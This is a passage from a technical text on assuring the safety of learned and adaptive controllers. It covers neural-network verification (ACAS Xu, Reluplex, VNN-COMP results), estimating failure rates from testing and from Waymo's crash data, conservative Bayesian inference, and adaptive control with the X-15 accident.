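A reviewer can trace any TCAS advisory to the rules that produced it, but may find no record of why a threshold has its value. The reasons behind ACAS X are easier to examine, because reviewers can compare its assumed reaction times with recordings of real pilots and debate whether a reversal should be penalized more heavily.

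The decisions are harder to follow, because a table of numbers contains no chain of reasoning. The 2010 Lincoln Laboratory report anticipated this and concluded that reviewers would need confidence in the method that generates the logic as well as in the logic itself. Ordinary software testing also helps less, because testers often try to run every path through a program, and Jeannin and colleagues point out that most of the crucial decisions in ACAS X come from interpolating numbers. But the table has a finite number of entries in a uniform format, so a computer can check every one against a formula.

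The network has no entries for reviewers to inspect. They can compare its outputs with the table's at all 120 million states, but the network also accepts every input between those states, where no stored value determines its output. To rule out a bad advisory across a whole range of distances and angles, reviewers need a proof about the network's arithmetic. Later researchers produced such proofs for ACAS Xu networks with tools such as Reluplex.

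## Proving properties of a trained network

Proving a property of a network means showing that its output stays in an allowed set for every input in a given set. For an ACAS Xu network, the input set might be all situations in which an intruder is close ahead and approaching, and the allowed set might be every advisory except "clear of conflict". A verification tool analyzes the whole input set at once and proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

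### Why exact checking is hard

Most networks that these tools handle consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is on if its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input, and is otherwise off and outputs zero. For any one pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But there can be too many patterns to check one by one. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns.

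Tools can skip most of these patterns, but exact checking is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. It is this hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c be inputs that stand for true (1) or false (0). The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 if it is true. A second piece, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out values in between. Finding an input that makes all such pieces output zero is the same as solving the puzzle, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

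*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between tools that includes 100 of these encoded puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Three tools solved them all, so the worst case is a poor guide to how long it will take to verify a particular network.

### Bounds and splitting

Suppose a tiny network decides whether to brake at one fixed gap. It calculates a score from the speed v and brakes if the score is at least 1:

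score = ReLU(v − 10) − ReLU(v − 12)

The property to prove is that the car brakes at every speed from 18 to 20 m/s. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each part of the network. The first unit lies between 8 and 10 and the second between 6 and 8, so the score lies between 8 − 8 = 0 and 10 − 6 = 4. These bounds don't prove the property, because they allow scores below 1.

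The true score is 2 at all these speeds. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats the two units as independent, as if the first could receive a speed of 18 while the second received 20. Splitting the range at 19 reduces this error. From 18 to 19 m/s, the first unit is between 8 and 9 and the second is between 6 and 7, so the score is between 1 and 3. The score is also between 1 and 3 from 19 to 20 m/s, which completes the proof.

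Better tools track how each unit depends on the input. Between 11 and 14 m/s, interval bounds put the score between −1 and 4. Whether the second unit is on or off, its output never exceeds the line ⅔(v − 11), which joins its values at the two ends of the range. The score is therefore at least (v − 10) − ⅔(v − 11), which is 1 at 11 m/s and rises to 2 at 14 m/s. This proves the property without splitting.

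When the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem and bounds each part, a procedure called branch-and-bound. It can split the range of an input, as above, or consider separately the cases where an undecided unit is on and where it is off. Halving the range of each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs gives 32 boxes. Doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would give a 925-digit number of boxes, so for image networks the tools usually split units. Many tools also search for a counterexample first, since a single one disproves the property.

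### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which adapts a standard method for solving linear constraints to networks with ReLUs. They tested it on 45 ACAS Xu networks of about 13,000 parameters each. Researchers still use their ten properties as a benchmark. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

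In the 2025 competition, three tools completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 s per check. They proved that the network satisfied the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, won in 2025. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, and Kaulen and colleagues' result tables show that all 124 it missed involved image classifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Of the 209 it missed, 207 involved networks that take images as input or generate them. Its success rate fell slightly, from 95% to 94%, but the 2026 track included harder benchmarks that entrants had not voted into the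 2025 track.

These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
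| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a tool can solve a problem seems to depend less on the network's size than on how many inputs can vary at once and how loosely the tool has to bound each operation. The largest network in the table has no unsolved problems, partly because some of its properties let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are small, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases.

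### Wrong answers from the tools

A verification tool can itself have bugs. For one benchmark in a 2025 competition, the designers hid a counterexample in each of 50 problems, so any reported proof was suspect. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18. All 30 earned full marks under the competition's strictest rule for checking counterexamples, but all were counted as wrong when the organisers allowed an error of one millionth in the network's output.

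Something similar happened with the CIFAR-100 image classifiers. A tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 problems had both a reported proof and a counterexample. NNV ranked first on that benchmark under the strict rule. NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflicting results.

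A false proof can go unnoticed when nobody finds a counterexample. In 2026 a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools.

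α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers in the main track in 2025 and one in 2026. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, had none and solved 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. The weakest result came from an unfinished tool called Agate, with 955 wrong answers, to which a last-minute bug in its output of counterexamples contributed.

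A competition can catch errors by comparing tools' results, but a manufacturer may have only one tool. The organisers want tools to eventually produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. KeYmaera X already works in much the same way for designed rules.

### From the network to the loop

Suppose the fixed gap in the tiny braking network is 15.6 m. The proof that the network brakes at 18 m/s is correct, but the car needs 27 m to stop from that speed, so it hits the obstacle at 11.7 m/s. The proof covers only the network's output, but safety depends on the whole loop of network, brakes and road.

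Closed-loop reachability is the most direct way to include the plant. A tool starts with a set of states, bounds the network's actions, uses the plant model to bound the next states, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a collision, the loop is safe for that length of time. But the bounds can grow quickly. For example, a network might control the earlier plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), by reproducing u = −0.7x. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.7 and 0.7. A tool that doesn't track the connection between x and u bounds the next state between −1.9 and 1.9. After ten steps its bound is 613, although the true deviation is below 0.001.

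Tools such as CORA and NNV use shapes that preserve much of this connection, but some error still builds up. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, says that in practice this error limits guarantees to seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

He proposes dividing the work. A theorem prover shows that a simple set of rules, called a control envelope, keeps the plant safe for all time. A network verifier then shows that the network always obeys the envelope. This works well for the learned braking rule from the section on failures, whose border was the line d = 3v − 16⅔ (rounded there to 16.7). The envelope is the rule proved safe earlier, which brakes if d is below 0.5v + v²/12. The line exceeds that threshold by

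(v − 10)(20 − v)/12

which is never negative between 10 and 20 m/s. At those speeds, the network brakes whenever the envelope requires it. Because the car keeps its speed until it brakes and never reverses that decision, the earlier proof now covers the learned rule for any length of drive that starts in this range. Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints and could not handle the v² directly, but Mitsch cites a method that extends them to such cases.

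A similar argument works when a network imitates a designed controller. If a verifier proves that the network's action stays within 0.1 of −0.7x for deviations up to 5, the error acts like the gusts considered earlier, and the plant settles to within about 0.2 of its target. Schoellig and colleagues list this kind of robustness margin as a way to keep a plant within its limits despite imitation error. The error bound has to be proved over the whole range rather than taken from the demonstrations.

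### Learned Lyapunov functions and safe sets

For complicated plants, engineers may not be able to write down a Lyapunov function or a safe set. Training can produce a candidate, which a verifier can then check. The usual method is to combine the controller, the plant model and the candidate Lyapunov function V into one network that takes the state as input and outputs the change in V over one step. To prove stability, the verifier must show that this output is negative throughout a region.

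Suppose the same plant has an actuator that can deliver at most 1 in either direction, the controller applies −0.7x up to that limit, and V = |x|. The plant, the controller and V can all be written with ReLUs. A verifier could prove that V falls for every deviation between 0.1 and 4.9. For deviations up to 6, it would return a counterexample such as x = 6, where the actuator is too weak to reduce the deviation. The region must exclude a small area around zero because V is already at its minimum at zero and cannot fall further.

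The drone benchmark in the table follows this pattern. The plant is a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Each of the 80 problems covers a random ring of states around the target. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with results, and it solved all 80. Vibecheck matched it in 2026, and two other tools found some counterexamples but completed no proofs.

Another benchmark tests learned safe sets for plants with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that the set contains no harmful state and that the controller never lets the plant leave it. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved this for six of 12 candidates and found counterexamples for the other six. The designers supplied each candidate before and after fine-tuning, so the six that failed may well be the versions from before fine-tuning.

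An airliner or a power station has many more than six state variables, and these benchmarks do not establish how much larger a system the methods can handle.

### Extracting a decision tree

Developers can instead replace the network with a model that is easier to check, such as a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of comparisons like "is v above 15?". To extract a tree from a trained policy, they run the policy, record its actions and fit the tree to them. VIPER, a 2018 method by Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama, uses a form of DAgger with the network as the expert, and gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences.

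A tree for the braking car could divide speeds from 10 to 20 m/s into four bands and store one braking distance for each:

| Speed | Brake if the gap is below |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12.5 m/s | 19.3 m |
| 12.5 to 15 m/s | 26.3 m |
| 15 to 17.5 m/s | 34.3 m |
| 17.5 to 20 m/s | 43.4 m |

A reviewer can check each row with one calculation, because the required distance increases with speed, so only the top of each band matters. However, the car brakes about 9 m too early just above 17.5 m/s. Forty bands would reduce the excess to about 1 m but make the tree ten times as large.

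The proof applies to the tree, so the manufacturer has to install the tree and accept any loss of performance. If the network stays in the car, the tree explains it only approximately. Mitsch suggests using a related tool, Fanoos, to describe what a network does in each region of its inputs, then giving those descriptions to a theorem prover and a network verifier. For camera images, a tree that compares individual pixels would be either useless or enormous.

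### Rounding errors and the plant model

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 before subtracting, but 1 if it subtracts first. A network adds up many numbers, and different processors may do so in different orders. During the 2025 competition, the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

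Rounding can make the learned braking rule unsafe even when the proof for the exact numbers is correct. If a program stores the rule's border as 3v − 16.7 instead of 3v − 16⅔, a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking at a gap of 43.30 m instead of 43.33 m. At a gap of 43.31 m, it therefore holds its speed for another half second, which leaves 33.31 m when it needs 33.33 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 0.5 m/s. A margin of 10 cm would prevent this.

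The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly but give full marks if its output is within 0.0001 of breaking the property. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. So at least one problem has both a proof and a counterexample, and neither result incurred a penalty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that, under their rule, the outcome of such borderline cases can depend on the software that runs the network. PyRAT can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but its proof may not hold if the car uses a different chip.

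The plant model is usually a larger source of error. A wet road makes the statement about the car false, even though every statement about the braking network remains true. In the drone benchmark, the plant model is itself a small network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion. Applying the result to a real drone would require bounding both the error of that approximation and the difference between the equations and the drone's actual motion.

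### Small controllers and cameras

There is now strong evidence that these methods are good enough for small controllers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved every problem on ACAS Xu, the drone, the learned safe sets and cruise control, and 68 of 69 problems on networks that predict how to run a power grid. An engineer who can state a property of such a network in terms of speeds, distances or voltages can expect an answer, often within minutes. Most of the remaining work is choosing the right properties and justifying the plant model, as it is for a designed rule. Proving all ten ACAS Xu properties, for example, doesn't prove that two aircraft will never collide.

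Nobody has a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one, so researchers cannot formally state the property that a network using camera images should satisfy. They usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the network's answer for one particular image stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. For the vision transformers, the permitted change is one brightness level out of 255. The missing traffic cones and printed walls that caused learned drivers to fail in Fail2Drive change images far more than that.

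Even these narrow properties often fail. On the traffic-sign networks, with changes of 1 to 15 levels, no tool proved any of the 45 properties in either year, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 in 2025 and 36 in 2026. A benchmark on camera movement had better results, with 99 of 100 problems solved, but the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 m/s covers in half a microsecond.

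Developers can train image networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. One network, trained for changes of up to 2 levels, classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the answer both correct and robust for 66%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

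A more promising approach is to describe images indirectly, through the inputs of a network that generates them. In one benchmark, a generator network draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. With only five inputs to consider, α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 problems in 2026. The proof covers every picture the generator can draw within the chosen ranges, but engineers still have to test how well those pictures represent what a real camera sees.

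## Estimating failure rates from testing and operation

Nobody can yet prove that a network using camera images will brake for every pedestrian, so evidence about the safety of such systems comes largely from running them and counting failures. The amount of running needed depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

### The 3/λ rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the failure-free run has to be so long that a system failing at rate λ would get through it only 5% of the time:

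e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = 2.996/λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below λ takes about 3/λ hours, miles or demands of testing without a failure. This is why the flawed braking rule that failed in one approach out of 10,000 needed about 30,000 test approaches. One failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7/λ, and two raise it to 6.3/λ.

The 95% confidence level means that a system worse than the bound had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a system that passed meets the bound. If 99 of every 100 systems tested are slightly too unreliable, about five of them will pass along with the one good system, so most of the systems that pass will be too unreliable.

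For airliners, the usual limit on catastrophic failures is one per billion hours. Showing that a system meets this limit by the 3/λ rule takes 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. The limit is not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years of flying.

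### Why testing alone cannot show such low rates

Even with many copies tested at once, very low failure rates can take too long to measure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten such computers.

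Testers could instead fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

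Voting among programs written by different teams, like voting among the channels of a reactor trip system, helps only if they seldom fail together. Testing cannot establish this when failures are very rare. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in several billion hours. But if two fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

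These limits apply equally to hand-written and trained software, except in systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a day could reach the target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. The exception doesn't apply to a flight-control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

Engineers can also design systems that don't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that don't allow engineers to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible for some systems. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further.

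### How many miles for deaths on the road?

In 2013, US road crashes killed 32,028 people over roughly 3 trillion miles of driving (Fortune, 2016). *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the 3/λ rule, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim of a rate that low. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

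Those 275 million miles would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Showing a death rate 20% lower would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

Waymo has since driven almost the first of these distances. Its cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, the latest total Waymo has published. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its published rates correspond to roughly these numbers of crashes:

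| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Three is a small number, but the difference is too large to be luck. If the human figure is accurate, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%.

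*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, divided the crashes in Waymo's first 56.7 million miles into 11 types. The largest improvement over human drivers was at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of airbag crashes was 91% lower (76% to 98%). No type of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers. Waymo's newer figures show a much smaller reduction, 48%, in rear-end injury crashes, which now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

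### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo has to report even minor contacts, while many human crashes never reach the police. To allow for this, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark to include them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

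The choice of city affects the estimated reduction more. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmarks differ. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate varies fairly little, from 0.52 to 0.86.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. But even if these drivers caused half of the 58 serious crashes and drove hardly any of the miles, Waymo's three crashes would still be about 90% below the remaining 29. Newer cars also explain little of the gap. In a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of drivers in general and 90% below those of people driving recent models.

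Some of Waymo's cars travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes. Crashes are more common late at night, but the mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day.

Quartz reports further criticism that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, that severe crashes are few, and that much of the research comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo does publish the data behind its comparisons, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. There is a strong case that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same city streets, but the comparison leaves out snow and freeways. It also covers the whole service, including software that checks each planned path and remote staff who advise the car, so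 it does not measure a learned driving rule by itself.

### Why the record cannot settle the death rate

At the national rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's requirement, and a single death would raise that requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious crashes and says it has too few miles to analyze deaths separately.

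A large reduction in serious crashes makes a low death rate likely but does not prove it. If each of Waymo's three serious crashes had killed one person, Waymo would still have 95% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, but its death rate would be about the national average. The national average is a poor comparison for city streets, and Waymo advises against using it.

Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of miles by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes people cause, but it cannot reveal a new kind that only software would cause.

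### The same software in the same use

The 3/λ rule assumes a constant failure rate, so it strictly applies only to a single version of the software. Waymo combines the miles driven by many versions, including some it later recalled, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. It judges each new version through separate checks before release. The combined mileage record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo develops software than about its newest release.

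An update can also make a system worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that past improvement does not rule one out. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted trends to 528 occasions over 51 months when control of a Waymo test car passed to its human driver. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next takeover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for judging safety, because a forecast based on earlier versions would not reflect a harmful update until the next failure.

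The conditions of use also have to resemble those of the test. A braking rule might never fail on dry roads but fail in one of every 1,000 approaches on wet ones. If 1% of the test approaches are on wet roads, the rule has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a failure. After such a test, the testers would claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which is correct for the mix of roads they tested. In a city where a third of approaches are on wet roads, the rule would fail once in every 3,000 approaches.

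Successes in a long run of tests under similar conditions are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that further failure-free testing can eventually reduce the confidence of an assessor who allows for possible correlation between tests. A very long run without failures may mean that the tests have stayed in easy conditions, where even an unreliable system would succeed.

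### Crediting earlier evidence without optimism

Before a car first drives on a public road, its developers have simulated it and tested its parts, and they may have proved that a simple backup system can stop it. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with results from road driving. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as results arrive. When the results contain few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody has evidence for.

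Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to specify only the part of the prior they can justify. For example, the assessor might be 90% confident that a self-driving car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the final claim.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked through an example in which nobody has died in the test. The worst prior then gives a 90% probability to a car that exactly meets the goal and 10% to a car only just worse than human drivers. The second car is the hardest kind of bad car to detect because, of all bad cars, it is the most likely to get through the test.

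After 69 million miles without a death, the calculation is:

- **Car that meets the goal.** It had a 99.3% chance of a death-free test. Multiplied by the prior of 0.9, this gives 0.893.
- **Car just worse than human drivers.** It had a 47.1% chance. Multiplied by 0.1, this gives 0.047.

The probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is now 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The required distance depends heavily on the prior confidence:

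| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from their formula. With 90% prior confidence, the car needs to drive only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but somebody has to justify being 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. One of the researchers behind the method made a similar point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list. Strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving depends heavily on prior confidence.

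By the same formula, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor said only that the death rate was at or below the goal, and Zhao and colleagues allow the rate to be as low as one per 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never have had a fatal crash, so in the worst case the death is overwhelming evidence that the car does not meet the goal.

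The method also shows how much the miles driven before an update can count after it. Suppose the previous version drove 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million further miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million. This is more than the previous version needed, because the assessor had strong evidence that the previous version met the goal and has only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

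### Logs that omit the type of failure

Even a conservative calculation can be too optimistic if the records leave out important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to let a car follow its planned path or to intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed, not how.

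Taking the type of failure into account makes no difference if no failures have occurred, but it can matter a great deal after one. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many more correct decisions the monitor would then need to make to regain 95% confidence. In one case, the number was about 1,000 times larger when the calculation included the type of failure.

In another case, no amount of further success was enough. The assessor had set a lower limit on the monitor's total failure probability but not on the probability of each type of failure, so a good monitor might raise occasional false alarms but never miss a danger. A missed danger rules out that kind of good monitor, and in the worst case the assessor had no other kind in mind. The assessor can't detect this contradiction from a log that records only "one failure".

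Developers can avoid the problem by recording the type of each failure and by finding evidence for how rare each type could realistically be. Recording the type can be difficult because, when the monitor makes a car brake, somebody has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad also warn that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment.

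### What designed rules still need from operation

A proof is strong prior evidence that a rule is safe, so the estimate of the rule's failure rate depends less on miles driven. The proof of the designed braking rule covers every gap and speed, so testers don't need to sample them. They still need to check the proof's assumptions, such as the assumption that the brakes always slow the car at 6 m/s².

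Engineers can often check a physical assumption with far fewer tests than the 3/λ rule suggests, because they can measure how close each test came to failing. For example, 300 test stops might average 8 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.4. Counting successes would show only that fewer than one stop in 100 falls below 6 m/s². But 6 m/s² is five standard deviations below the average, so if the variation follows a normal distribution, only about one stop in 3.5 million would be that weak. Showing this by counting successes alone would take about 10 million stops. The normal distribution is itself an assumption, and 300 stops on dry roads provide no information about braking on ice.

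Measurements like these are much less helpful for software. Littlewood and Strigini note that software fails under specific combinations of events, whereas a physical part usually fails under too much of some identifiable stress. The integer overflow described earlier produced no warning signs at 59 m/s, just below the speed at which the car stopped braking.

A learned rule can also need fewer test miles if it has been verified. The learned braking rule that has been proved to brake early enough between 10 and 20 m/s needs no more road testing at those speeds than the designed rule. A network that estimates the gap from camera images still needs the test miles, even if it passes its estimate to a designed rule.

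Service experience can also reveal differences between the real system and the model used in a proof, but only if the relevant conditions arise. On the 737 MAX, no number of flights with working angle-of-attack sensors would have revealed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

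## Changing a rule in service

A braking rule designed for 6 m/s² will keep assuming 6 m/s² when the brake pads wear down. There are three main ways to change such a rule after it enters service:

- **Self-adjusting gains.** The controller alters a few of its own numbers as it runs, using a fixed formula. Engineers call this adaptive control and have flown it since the late 1950s.
- **Online learning.** A neural network keeps updating its weights in service, so thousands of numbers may change.
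- **Retraining.** Developers collect data from service, train a new version offline and install it as an update.

Only retraining lets people test each new version before it controls anything.

### The simplest adaptive law

In a common form of adaptive control, engineers write a reference model that specifies how the plant should respond to a command w. The error e is the response that the model specifies minus the one the plant actually gives. The controller multiplies the command by a gain k and corrects the gain after each step:

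k ← k + γwe

The number γ sets how fast the gain adapts. The gain rises if the plant does less than a positive command requires, and stops changing when the error is zero. This law resembles the MIT rule. Hovakimyan, who works on adaptive flight control, traces that rule and several others to the search for autopilots that could work across a wide range of speeds and altitudes.

Suppose a car's worn brakes deliver only half the commanded deceleration, so the right gain is 2. The target deceleration is 4 m/s², and the controller starts with k = 1 and γ = 0.1. The car decelerates at 2 m/s², so the error is 2 and the gain rises by 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, to 1.8. The next attempt gives 3.6 m/s² and the one after that 3.92.

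The same law fails if the controller commands 7 m/s². The first correction overshoots, and each error is then 1.45 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. The corrections grow with the square of the command, so a law that works in gentle braking can be unstable in hard braking. Dividing each correction by w² solves this particular problem. A fixed linear controller doesn't have it, because the stability of a linear loop doesn't depend on the size of the command.

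### The X-15 accident

One of the three X-15 rocket planes had a controller that adjusted its own gain during flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This is much like repeating Ziegler and Nichols's tuning method continuously.

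The approach suited an aircraft that flew from thick air almost into space, where its control surfaces had nearly no effect. Over 65 flights, the controller gave nearly the same response in essentially all aerodynamic conditions, and its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. But the pilot's commands could make it lower the gain at a bad moment. At other times the gain rose above the stable limit, and mechanical and electrical limits in the system then let the aircraft's motion diverge.

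On 15 November 1967, an electrical fault in an experiment on board an X-15 disturbed the aircraft's guidance and control electronics. The pilot, Michael Adams, lost control at 230,000 ft and close to Mach 5, and the aircraft went into a spin. It came out of the spin, but the gain of its adaptive controller was too high, and it pitched up and down more and more violently until it broke up, killing Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

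The adaptive controller was only part of the cause. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says the controller "contributed to" an accident that began with the electrical fault. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, emphasise that failures of the power supply, controls and instruments also affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, add that the experiment's equipment had not been properly tested. The controller's clearest contribution came after the spin, when its high gain sustained the oscillation.

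*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) re-analyses the flight with a modern adaptive controller. The controller's design uses a Lyapunov function and allows for actuators reaching their limits. Such a controller might have prevented the oscillation, but it would not have fixed the wiring or the pilot's instruments.

### Rohrs's counterexamples

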